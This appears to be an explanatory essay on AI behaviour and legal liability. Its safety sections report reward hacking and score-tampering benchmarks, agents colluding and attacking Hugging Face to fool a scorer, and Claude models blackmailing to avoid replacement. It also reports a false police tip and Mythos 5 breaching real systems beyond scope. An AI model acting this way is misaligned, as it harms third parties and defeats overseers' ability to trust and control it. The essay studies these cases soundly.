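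The differences can be large. In another experiment published in 2020, Tom McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor.

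Those copies were trained with the same code and the same examples, so the developers' instructions do not explain why one copy can often tell who visited whom and another cannot. Google researchers later released 25 copies of the language model BERT, trained from different random starting points, so that others could check whether a finding about one copy held for the rest.

In these experiments, the researchers knew what kind of weakness they were looking for. A hospital that plans to buy a different camera can test the copies with that camera and pick the one that performs best, but it can't do this for a change it doesn't expect.

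### Points without the work

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Their training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic scorer awards points, and the training program makes whatever earned points more likely. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines reward hacking as a model improving its measured score by exploiting gaps in the measurement instead of improving the intended result. The survey cites cases recorded by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which models tampered with the timer on a test or used stored answers.

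Measured rates of cheating vary widely between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tested agents with tools, found exploits in 13.9% of cases for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and none for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. R1-Zero is DeepSeek-V3 with added reinforcement learning, and V3's rate was only 0.6%. This suggests that the added training taught the model to cheat, though a single pair of models is limited evidence.

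Claude Opus 4.5 did far worse in *SpecBench* (2026). When asked to write faster code for graphics chips, it hacked the score 84% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex did so 70.5% of the time. Having the agents criticise their own work cut the average rate from 78.5% to about 59% at best, and at some settings did not help. The gap between the score and the real quality of the work also widened as the agents were given more steps.

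The two benchmarks used different tasks and counting methods, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Still, a model can show little or no cheating in one test and cheat constantly in another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted loopholes in 21 text games, also found that a model's cheating rate in one setting does not predict its rate in others.

Badly designed tasks seem to make cheating more common. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave three commercial coding agents programming problems and measured how often they typed in the answers to particular tests instead of solving the problem. On clear problems, the rates were 0.7%, 2.1% and 0%. On ambiguous problems, whose tests reject some answers that a reader could fairly call correct, the rates were 44.4%, 33.3% and 22.2%. These match four, three and two cases out of nine, so the ambiguous set may have been very small. The benchmark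 also found that reward hacking had declined over time in Anthropic's reasoning models.

Developers still have to deal with it in newer models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February, while training Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to its answers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for loopholes, misconfiguration or other faults.

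Nobody had written the model's disclaimers, though somebody at Anthropic had written the reward for honesty. A person reading that reward would have learned what the company wanted and might well have expected the model to do it.

### Insecure code and blackmail

Reward hacking still raises a score that somebody wrote, but training can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that the training examples never mention.

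In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained finished chat models on about 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes without warning the user. The models then gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. GPT-4o did so about 20% of the time on a set of questions the researchers had selected. The effect did not arise when the researchers used secure code, or insecure code presented as educational. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

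The educational version is the most informative part of the experiment. Both sets of examples contained insecure code, but in the educational set the user had a good reason to ask for it, and that prevented the broader change. A person checking both sets line by line would have found security holes but no hostile remarks. The result is limited because the researchers chose the questions and most of GPT-4o's answers were still harmless.

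Anthropic has run experiments that are closer to ordinary practice. In November 2025 it published one that used real coding tasks from Claude's development. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, which nobody had trained it to do. In August 2026 Anthropic described training another model on 80 of the company's own training tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside companies and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before the extra training did not go nearly as far, nor did several public Claude models. However, Anthropic had deliberately chosen faulty tasks, and another language model simulated every outside system.

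In simulated office scenarios that Anthropic ran in 2025, Claude models acting as an email assistant threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being replaced, in up to 96% of runs. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company now traces this behaviour to internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. If Anthropic is right, the likely source of the blackmail was text written by people who had no part in building the models.

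These experiments can make failures look more purposeful than they usually are. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper by researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program, divided models' errors into bias, the part that recurs when a model repeats a task, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. As tasks got harder and reasoning longer, variance came to dominate, according to Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Says AI Is Too Stupid to Be Dangerous. Critics Disagree* (2026). This may ease concerns about models secretly pursuing plans, but it may also make accidents harder to investigate, because the cause of an error is easier to find when the error recurs.

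### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. Within days about 700 of them were attacking Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how this happened. The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some began assigning work to others. The agents had a universal cheat within four hours, according to a summary of the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

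The cheat would have worked, because OpenAI had never set up the scorer to check how the agents got their answers. But the agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. Most of those that joined the attack on Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked. METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

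OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the model behind most of the activity was a research prototype the company had not intended to release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) stresses that nobody had specifically authorised the actions in this and two other incidents that summer. But people had designed the test, set the permissions and left the agents running. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

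METR's account has gaps. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded the earlier training, where its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did and the reasons the agents wrote down, but not how training had made them so persistent. In *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, The Decoder reports that METR has since urged AI companies to log such incidents and to have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, for their causes in training and use.

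### A false tip to the police

In a smaller incident the same month, Anthropic set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

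Anthropic's Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in their records, marked as spam.

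A programmer writing a web tool by hand could have kept it from filling in forms by not writing the code for that. Anthropic's staff started with a model that could already do almost anything on a web page, so they had to try to list what it should not do.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the police tip with three other kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a software flaw, reaching data behind a fee or an access token, and getting around the limits of the model's own web tool. Some of the cases involved US government websites. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task. The police tip does not fit that explanation well, because nothing was blocking the model. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content.

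Anthropic also says that these cases had minimal effects. That seems believable for a tip that ended up in a spam folder, but Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic was investigating itself. It did not say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it had reviewed, so outsiders cannot calculate how often its models do such things.

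### Reading the behaviour back out of the weights

The bank in the lending example could work out from its classifier's three weights how much extra income an applicant needs for each missed payment. Interpretability researchers want to do something similar for networks with billions of weights. They study which internal numbers, called activations, a network produces as it handles an input, and how changing those numbers affects the output.

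In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. No programmer wrote this method. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it wrongly described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. The researchers also reported that their technique gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

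Interpretability research can also sometimes find a cause of bad behaviour. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* describes a pattern inside an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that researchers labelled "desperation". The pattern grew stronger when the model was under pressure, and it made blackmail and cheating more likely.

Anthropic used newer tools to investigate a serious incident in 2026. Claude Mythos 5 was taking part in a hacking exercise and was told in its prompt that it had no internet access. Somebody had configured the test wrongly, so the model did have access. It published malicious code in a public software library, then used leaked credentials to enter a real security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that this was a simulation.

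To check whether that reasoning was sincere, the investigators used two tools. One translated the model's activations into paragraphs of English, and the other scored how closely the activations resembled those that usually come before a given word. Anthropic concluded only that the results "weakly" suggested a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state. The first tool can produce false statements, and the second returns only scores for single words. The team placed more trust in reading the model's written reasoning and asking it questions, even though models do not always write down what drives their behavior.

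Experiments on the model's behaviour produced clearer results. When the investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 one piece of evidence at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in only about 1% of its actions. In another experiment, the investigators inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

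As of late 2026, researchers can identify some of the concepts active inside a model, trace parts of simple computations, and sometimes change its behaviour by altering a pattern they have found. Unlike an engineer reading a hand-written loan rule, they cannot yet read a large network and list what it will do, or rule out a behaviour that nobody has thought to look for.

### Were these just engineering errors?

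A sceptic could say that the systems behaved this way because people chose poor objectives, trained them on poor data and gave them too much access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* took roughly this view of the Mythos 5 incident and three similar ones, arguing that a faulty setup had misled the models and that none had decided to break out.

A lot of evidence supports the sceptic's view. OpenAI's agents started cheating after people gave them impossible tasks. The instructions for the Philadelphia test had an obvious gap. Anthropic has found that faulty training tasks contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour, and it believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. Each of these was a human mistake that a more careful team might have avoided, so the sceptic is mostly right about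 who could have prevented the harm.

It explains less well why the models acted as they did. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, but withdrew that description in September. It said it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and now thought the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had meanwhile tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

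An ordinary software error also has a location in the code, and Fujitsu eventually found the one behind the Dalmellington transfers. Anthropic searched its training data and earlier models for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. In a reconstruction of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic suspects, but is not sure, that changes to its training tasks explain the improvement. It also does not know how well the 30% figure predicts the models' behavior outside a simulation.

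## Whose intention counts when a learned system acts?

Human mistakes may explain most of the harm that learned systems do, but some laws require more than a mistake. Spoofing, for example, is a crime only if the trader placed the orders meaning to cancel them. A learned trading agent can learn to place the same pattern of orders as Michael Coscia's program without anyone telling it to.

### A trading agent that learns to spoof

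In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) showed how this can happen in a simulated stock market with about 1,000 traders. Most compared the price with their own estimate of what the stock was worth. Ten high-frequency traders also watched the order book, the list of unfilled offers to buy and sell, to predict where the price would go next.

Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand, to check that spoofing was profitable. The program bought some stock, placed offers to buy more so that traders watching the order book would push the price up, then sold its stock and cancelled the offers. Byrd then replaced it with a learning agent that could buy immediately, offer to buy at slightly below the market price, sell, cancel its offers or do nothing. The agent's reward was the money it made or lost on each completed trade, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. It learned on its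 own that spoofing was the most profitable strategy.

Suppose a firm trains an agent like this and lets it trade futures on a real exchange. A prosecutor looking for the programmer's purpose will find only a reward for profit and a list of actions that honest traders routinely use. The programmer can truthfully testify that they didn't expect the agent's strategy.

Reading the finished agent would not help much. Byrd described the market to his agents with at most seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent held any stock, and gave them at most six actions. A full list of an agent's ratings of each action in each situation would therefore have at most 2⁷ × 6 = 768 entries. An expert could read the list, but nobody chose its entries, just as nobody chose the weights in the bank's loan classifier.

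### Does opacity defeat intent and causation?

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, imagined a similar case before Byrd ran his experiment. A neural network trades shares for profit and has access to a Twitter account. It learns to place and withdraw orders rapidly, and to retweet news before and after its trades. A share price crashes, the network profits, and investors sue. The designer gave it a lawful goal and cannot explain the retweets, so a court that asks what the designer intended will almost never find anyone liable. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a simulation close to this case, in which a trading agent that controlled posts on a social feed learned to manipulate another trader and raised its own profit by about 50%.

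Bathaee argues that the search for intent fails because the models are opaque. In a "strong" black box, nobody can tell which information mattered to a decision. In a "weak" one, an expert can roughly rank the inputs by importance but still cannot work out the strategy. Opacity makes a prosecutor's job harder, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The search also fails with an agent small enough to read, because no person decided on the strategy.

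Bathaee also argues that the legal tests of causation fail for opaque models. Liability usually depends on foreseeability, and if even the creator of a system cannot foresee what it will do, a reasonable person cannot either. This argument is less convincing, because a court usually needs only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable. Since Byrd published his results, a firm that rewards an agent for profit alone and lets it place and cancel orders can hardly call spoofing unforeseeable. Nor would the court need to inspect the model to trace the losses, since the exchange's records show the orders, the rise in price and who bought at the top. Bathaee himself proposes a somewhat similar test for opaque systems that run unsupervised, where he would ask whether the harm was a foreseeable result of using such a system at all.

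His argument about causation is stronger when the victim is the one using the opaque model. Someone who sues for fraud usually has to prove that they relied on the lie. If an investor's model bought shares in a company that had made up a research project, the investor may not know whether the false figures affected the purchase. An expert could change the figures and see whether the model still buys, but only if the investor kept a copy of the model as it was when it bought the shares.

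Several scholars think that courts can do more with opaque systems than Bathaee suggests. *Deconstructing Design Decisions* (Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, 2024) points out that people make black boxes by choosing a system's inputs and outputs and deciding which problems its developers will leave to others. Courts already examine such choices in product liability cases and could examine them in other cases. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency* (Kim, 2023) argues that calling AI autonomous and unpredictable misleads tort law, because the real difficulty is that so many people contribute to the harm.

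Judges could also demand explanations, as *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Deeks, 2019) recommends. How much they would learn depends on why the system is opaque. *AI's "Black Box" Problem* (Chesterman) notes that a court can order the disclosure of a secret system and an expert can explain a complicated one, but some systems are opaque by nature. People may have to accept those systems' decisions without an explanation, or not let machines make such decisions.

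These replies work well if the claim is that the trading firm was careless. A court could ask why the firm rewarded only profit, or why it never checked how often the agent cancelled its orders. But a bad answer would prove only that the firm designed the agent poorly, and spoofing requires an intent to cancel.

### What did the firm know, and when?

One option is to keep the focus on people but require a less demanding mental state than intention. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, apply this to the decision to release a system, since a developer can know that a system is risky without knowing what it will do. They argue that as evidence builds up about how persistently agents pursue their goals, developers will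 find it harder to claim they were unaware of the danger.

But Byrd quotes guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, that reckless trading "will not constitute a 'spoofing' violation". He concludes that an agent that spoofs inadvertently may not break the spoofing rule. The regulator has a separate rule against reckless fraud and manipulation, so the firm might still face a civil case.

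Wilful blindness comes closer. Bathaee suggests that a trader whose agent keeps placing and cancelling orders may come to suspect spoofing, and may count as wilfully blind if he then does nothing to monitor or limit the agent. The Supreme Court test he cites is stricter, requiring the defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A manager who cancels the daily report on unfilled orders might meet this test, but one who never thought to ask for a report would not.

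The result therefore depends on when somebody at the firm notices what the agent has learned. On its first morning, nobody knows. Suppose that after a month a compliance officer reports that other traders fill a third of the agent's sell orders but almost none of its buy orders. If the head of trading understands why and keeps the agent running because it makes money, a court could reasonably find that a person now intends the cancellations. The majority in *Quoine* reasoned similarly when it considered what the programmer knew up to the moment of the contract.

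This approach would catch the worst conduct, and it is fair to the people it punishes. But it gives firms a reason not to look too closely, and it does nothing for traders who lost money in the first month.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that the law stop looking for a mental state when an AI program acts. They argue that the law examines what people were thinking mainly to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a person who made threats online understood their effect, because it worried that a looser test would deter people from lawful speech. An AI program has no freedom to protect and would not hold back lawful speech for fear of a lawsuit.

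They propose that the law presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also propose that, where a human would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, the people who design and use a program should have to take reasonable care. Otherwise, a firm could lower its legal duties by replacing a human trader with a machine.

Under this approach, a court would ask what a careful firm would have done about spoofing, and Byrd offers one possible answer. Using about 2.6 million short sequences of simulated orders, roughly 3% of them from spoofers, he trained a second network to recognise spoofing. It gives each sequence a score between 0 and 1. In one version of his method, the agent's reward for a profitable trade is:

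reward = profit × (1 − spoofing score)

A spoofed trade that makes $300 and scores 0.9 is then worth $30 to the agent, while an honest trade that makes $100 and scores 0.05 is worth $95, so training favours the honest trade. Byrd reports that with the recogniser's guidance the agent avoided spoofing and still made a profit, though less than spoofing would have earned.

The precaution is imperfect. According to *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), another research group's model learned to spoof and to disguise its spoofing as legitimate market making. A court could still compare the firm's precautions with those available, which is much easier than trying to establish intent when no person intended the spoofing.

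Two US senators proposed something similar in a December 2023 bill, which Congress did not pass. As Ayres and Balkin describe it, the bill would have removed the need to prove a person's state of mind in breaches of securities law involving AI. The responsible person would have been strictly liable (liable without fault) unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

However, the argument from freedom has a gap, because even though a program cannot be frightened, the developers who would pay the damages or go to prison can be. A duty of reasonable care is a sensible basis for compensating the other traders, but it would be a harsh basis for prison. An engineer could be jailed for an oversight, while a trader who places the same orders by hand is guilty only if he meant to cancel them.

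### Intention without a person

Gervais and Nay would keep the idea of intention but treat it as a legal tool. Courts cannot see into minds, so they already infer intention from conduct, and they convict companies, which have no minds. A court could likewise treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding that the system is conscious or making it a legal person. The people and companies behind the system would still be responsible.

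One proposal suggests five factors for a court to consider: how independently the system acts, whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how dangerous the setting is. The same system might meet the standard for a civil claim but not for a crime.

To show that current agents behave in this way, the researchers ran two experiments. In one, an agent tried 50 times to build a small web server while their setup removed software it needed, blocked its access to files and corrupted its settings. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licences. Without being told to bluff, they invented budget limits and cost pressures that were not in their instructions.

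The bluffing result is more relevant to a trading firm because it is another case of agents misleading the other side when their instructions set only goals. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because both experiments used artificial tasks and, according to the paper, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code designed, ran and initially evaluated them with little human direction.

The spoofing agent would satisfy most of the five factors. A court could also run an experiment that would be impossible with a human trader. An expert could train a new agent with the firm's code in a simulated market where no other trader watches the order book. If the new agent never learns to place offers and cancel them, the original agent's offers were probably profitable only because they misled other traders.

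But two of the factors, opacity and a dangerous setting, are reasons for making it easier to hold somebody liable, not evidence of purpose. A legislature could do that openly without calling it intention. Gervais and Nay also do not attribute guilt to a machine in criminal law, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it. In criminal cases they would rely on recklessness and on new offences of creating danger, so the crime of spoofing, as Congress defined it, would still not cover the agent.

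### The firm as employer

Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even deliberate ones. Bathaee traces the idea to the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, whose example was a tavern servant who sells a customer bad wine. The customer can sue the tavern keeper, who did not order that sale but had given a general command to sell wine. The trading firm likewise gave its agent a general command to make money. Bathaee would apply this rule to AI that works unsupervised in dangerous settings, including closely connected markets. In other settings, Bathaee would ask only whether the firm was negligent.

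An employer is vicariously liable only for a wrong that its employee has committed. If the wrong requires an intention and the agent has none, the agent has committed no wrong for which the firm could be liable. Treating the agent like an employee therefore makes the firm liable for spoofing only if the law attributes an intention to the agent or stops requiring one. The comparison is more useful against the defense that the agent went further than the firm wanted, which California has restricted by statute.

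### Agents that have to obey the law

The law could require developers to build AI agents that refuse to break it, instead of deciding who is liable afterwards. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for high-stakes uses, especially in government, where officials are often immune from lawsuits. An agent would have legal duties but no rights. It would obey its user only within the law, unlike what the paper calls an "AI henchman", which would break the law whenever that served its user and the risk seemed worth taking.

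Many of those duties involve a mental state, so a court would still need a way to decide whether an agent had violated them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest looking at the agent's instructions, the methods its developer used to shape its behaviour, its written reasoning and perhaps one day its internal workings. The written reasoning needs particular caution, as the Mythos 5 incident showed.

They also suggest the simpler route of defining parallel offences without the mental element. An agent would commit one if it did the prohibited act and a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. A parallel offence of spoofing would cover the trading agent, because anyone who knew its record of cancellations would expect the next offers to mislead other traders.

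The proposal suits agents built on language models, which can read a statute and apply it to a new situation. Byrd's agent has no knowledge of law built in, so the developer of a similar system would need something like his spoofing recogniser. His results also support O'Keefe and colleagues' worry that lawless agents will find buyers because obeying the law puts users at a disadvantage. The agent that avoided spoofing made less money than it could have, so a trading firm would have little reason to choose it unless the law required the firm to do so.

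### What have courts and lawmakers decided?

Courts have begun to face these questions in defamation cases, where a claimant usually has to prove fault. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrongly told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl soon realized this was false and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI.

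In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Its reasons included that Riehl had not believed the accusation and that Walters had suffered no loss. On fault, the judge considered the company's conduct and what its people knew. Walters was a public figure, so he had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and he had no evidence that anyone there did. He could not show negligence either, because OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them, and he offered no evidence of what a more careful developer would have done. He argued that releasing a system known to make false statements was itself negligent, but the judge thought this would amount to liability without fault.

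The decision shows how much an objective standard depends on evidence about good practice. Ayres and Balkin had proposed treating a defamatory chatbot as a badly designed product, with duties to test it, filter its output and keep it updated. They insisted that a warning should not excuse a careless design. A claimant who could prove that competitors used a filter OpenAI lacked would have a better case than Walters. The decision is a trial court's ruling and does not bind other courts.

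The Hamburg regional court in Germany reached a different result in September 2025, in a case about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had falsely claimed on its own X account that the campaign group Campact was funded by taxpayers. The court treated the statement as xAI's own and issued a preliminary injunction against repeating it. German law does not require fault for this kind of order, so the court did not need to ask what anyone at xAI knew. Intention matters much less when a claimant wants the system to stop than when the claimant wants damages.

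Contract law has changed the most. In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact as legislation. It lets the parties to a contract agree on how to attribute the actions of an automated system. If they have not agreed, each action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. This rule covers learned systems as well as hand-written programs, and it does not depend on what a programmer was thinking.

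The model law also prevents the other party from relying on an automated system's action if the person using the system could not reasonably have expected that action, and the other party knew or should have known this. This rule is closer to Lord Mance's dissent in *Quoine* than to the majority's test, since it considers what both sides could reasonably have expected of the actual transaction. The rule would do little for the victims of a spoofing agent, because it protects a firm from people who exploit its system's mistakes, and in spoofing the firm's own system exploits other people.

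### Can a published constitution show what a developer meant?

AI companies now publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, as O'Keefe and colleagues quote it, tells models to "[c]omply with applicable laws" and not to take illegal actions directly. Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and keeps firm rules for a few especially dangerous cases. These documents record a developer's purpose in a way that the trading agent's reward for profit does not.

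Suppose the trading firm replaces its agent with one built on a language model whose developer has published such a document, and the new agent also spoofs. The developer could use the document to defend itself against a charge of intentional wrongdoing, by showing that it never wanted the model to do this. But the other traders could use it to support a charge of negligence, because a company that tells its model not to break the law has clearly considered that the model might.

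A court should not treat a document like Anthropic's constitution as a full account of what the developer intended. Anthropic wrote it for the public, and probably with lawyers in mind. The company does use it in training, so it carries more weight than a policy that is never applied, but the company also accepts that training may not produce the character it describes. It is also hard to hold anyone to an instruction to use good judgement, and only the firm rules give a court something definite to check.

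The training records are probably better evidence. Anthropic's staff, for example, could trace Claude Mythos Preview's excessive disclaimers to a reward for honesty. A claimant in the spoofing case should ask for records of what the developer and the firm rewarded, which tests they ran, and how they responded to the results. If the published document forbids market manipulation but the firm then trained the agent on profit alone, the reward is better evidence of what the firm was trying to get.

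## Can a company answer that the system acted on its own?

A claimant in negligence only has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and caused harm as a result, so a company cannot avoid liability by saying it never intended its AI system to behave as it did. It might still argue that nobody programmed the system to behave that way, and that the system acted on its own.

### Where the argument could enter a negligence claim

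Suppose a property manager trains an agent to cut the fuel bill for a block of flats, then lets it control the heating. During a cold week, the agent detects that one flat is empty and turns off its heating. A pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins the flat below. Nobody told the agent to do this, and the manager did not know it could happen.

To win her lawsuit, the neighbour downstairs has to prove that the manager owed her a duty of care, which is easy when someone controls the heating for a whole building. She also has to prove a breach, meaning that the manager did less than a careful person would have done, perhaps by not setting a minimum temperature. Then she has to prove causation, meaning that the pipe would not have burst if the manager had set one. Finally, she has to show that the damage was of a foreseeable kind.

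The manager could argue that the agent's decision broke the chain of causation. Courts sometimes accept this when an independent and extraordinary event comes between the careless act and the harm, such as an arsonist setting fire to rubbish that a landlord left in a hallway. But the manager deployed the agent, and a minimum temperature is a precaution against this kind of decision.

The company could also argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. That argument is weak here, because everyone knows that pipes freeze in unheated flats. It would be much stronger if the agent had cut the fuel bill by emailing the gas company in the neighbour's name and closing her account.

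The manager could also try to blame the agent, as if it were a careless employee acting alone. The premise used to rule this out, because a machine that did only what people programmed it to do made no decisions of its own. In 1972, for example, the judges in *State Farm* would not let an insurer blame its computer.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known attempt to shift blame to a machine is in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back,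 then applied within the 90 days. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not refund the fare difference.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" wording was Rivers's paraphrase of an argument that Air Canada had barely made, though the BBC later reported it as the airline's own.

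Rivers answered that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision is sensible but offers little guidance on learned systems. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers could not have known whether it had learned its answers or followed a script. He also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, though he had no evidence of how it had tested the chatbot. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, by contrast, the claimant lost partly because there was no evidence of what a more careful developer would have done.

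The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) describes the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The step was easy because the company had given its own customer wrong information on its own website. Extending the law is harder when an AI agent harms a stranger in a way that nobody at the company expected.

### California bars the defence

As a precaution, California barred companies from defending themselves by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. Assembly Bill 316, by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledged that there were "no examples of defendants successfully utilizing such defenses", and cited Air Canada as a defendant that had tried.

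Clause (a) of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) defines artificial intelligence as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" that influence its surroundings. A bank's loan classifier easily fits this definition, while a hand-written rule that refuses anyone earning less than £30,000 probably does not. Some programs will be borderline, but this matters little because a company could hardly claim that a rule its own staff wrote was acting autonomously.

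Clause (b) applies only to civil claims and covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. In the heating case, that would include the company that trained the agent, any firm that adapted it for blocks of flats, and the property manager. None of them may argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected to an earlier version of the bill, which lacked clause (c). They understood the wish to stop companies blaming their machines, but worried that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of other parties. The committee replied that claimants would still have to prove every part of their case and that defendants could still rebut it. Legislators nevertheless added clause (c) in September 2025 to protect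 evidence on those three subjects. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from one of the bill's sponsors to the governor, reports that the amendments removed the opposition and that the Legislature passed the bill unanimously.

The wording of clause (c) is a little odd, though the legislators' aim is clear enough. It preserves "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", but the defendant has to prove an affirmative defence, while the claimant normally has to prove causation and foreseeability.

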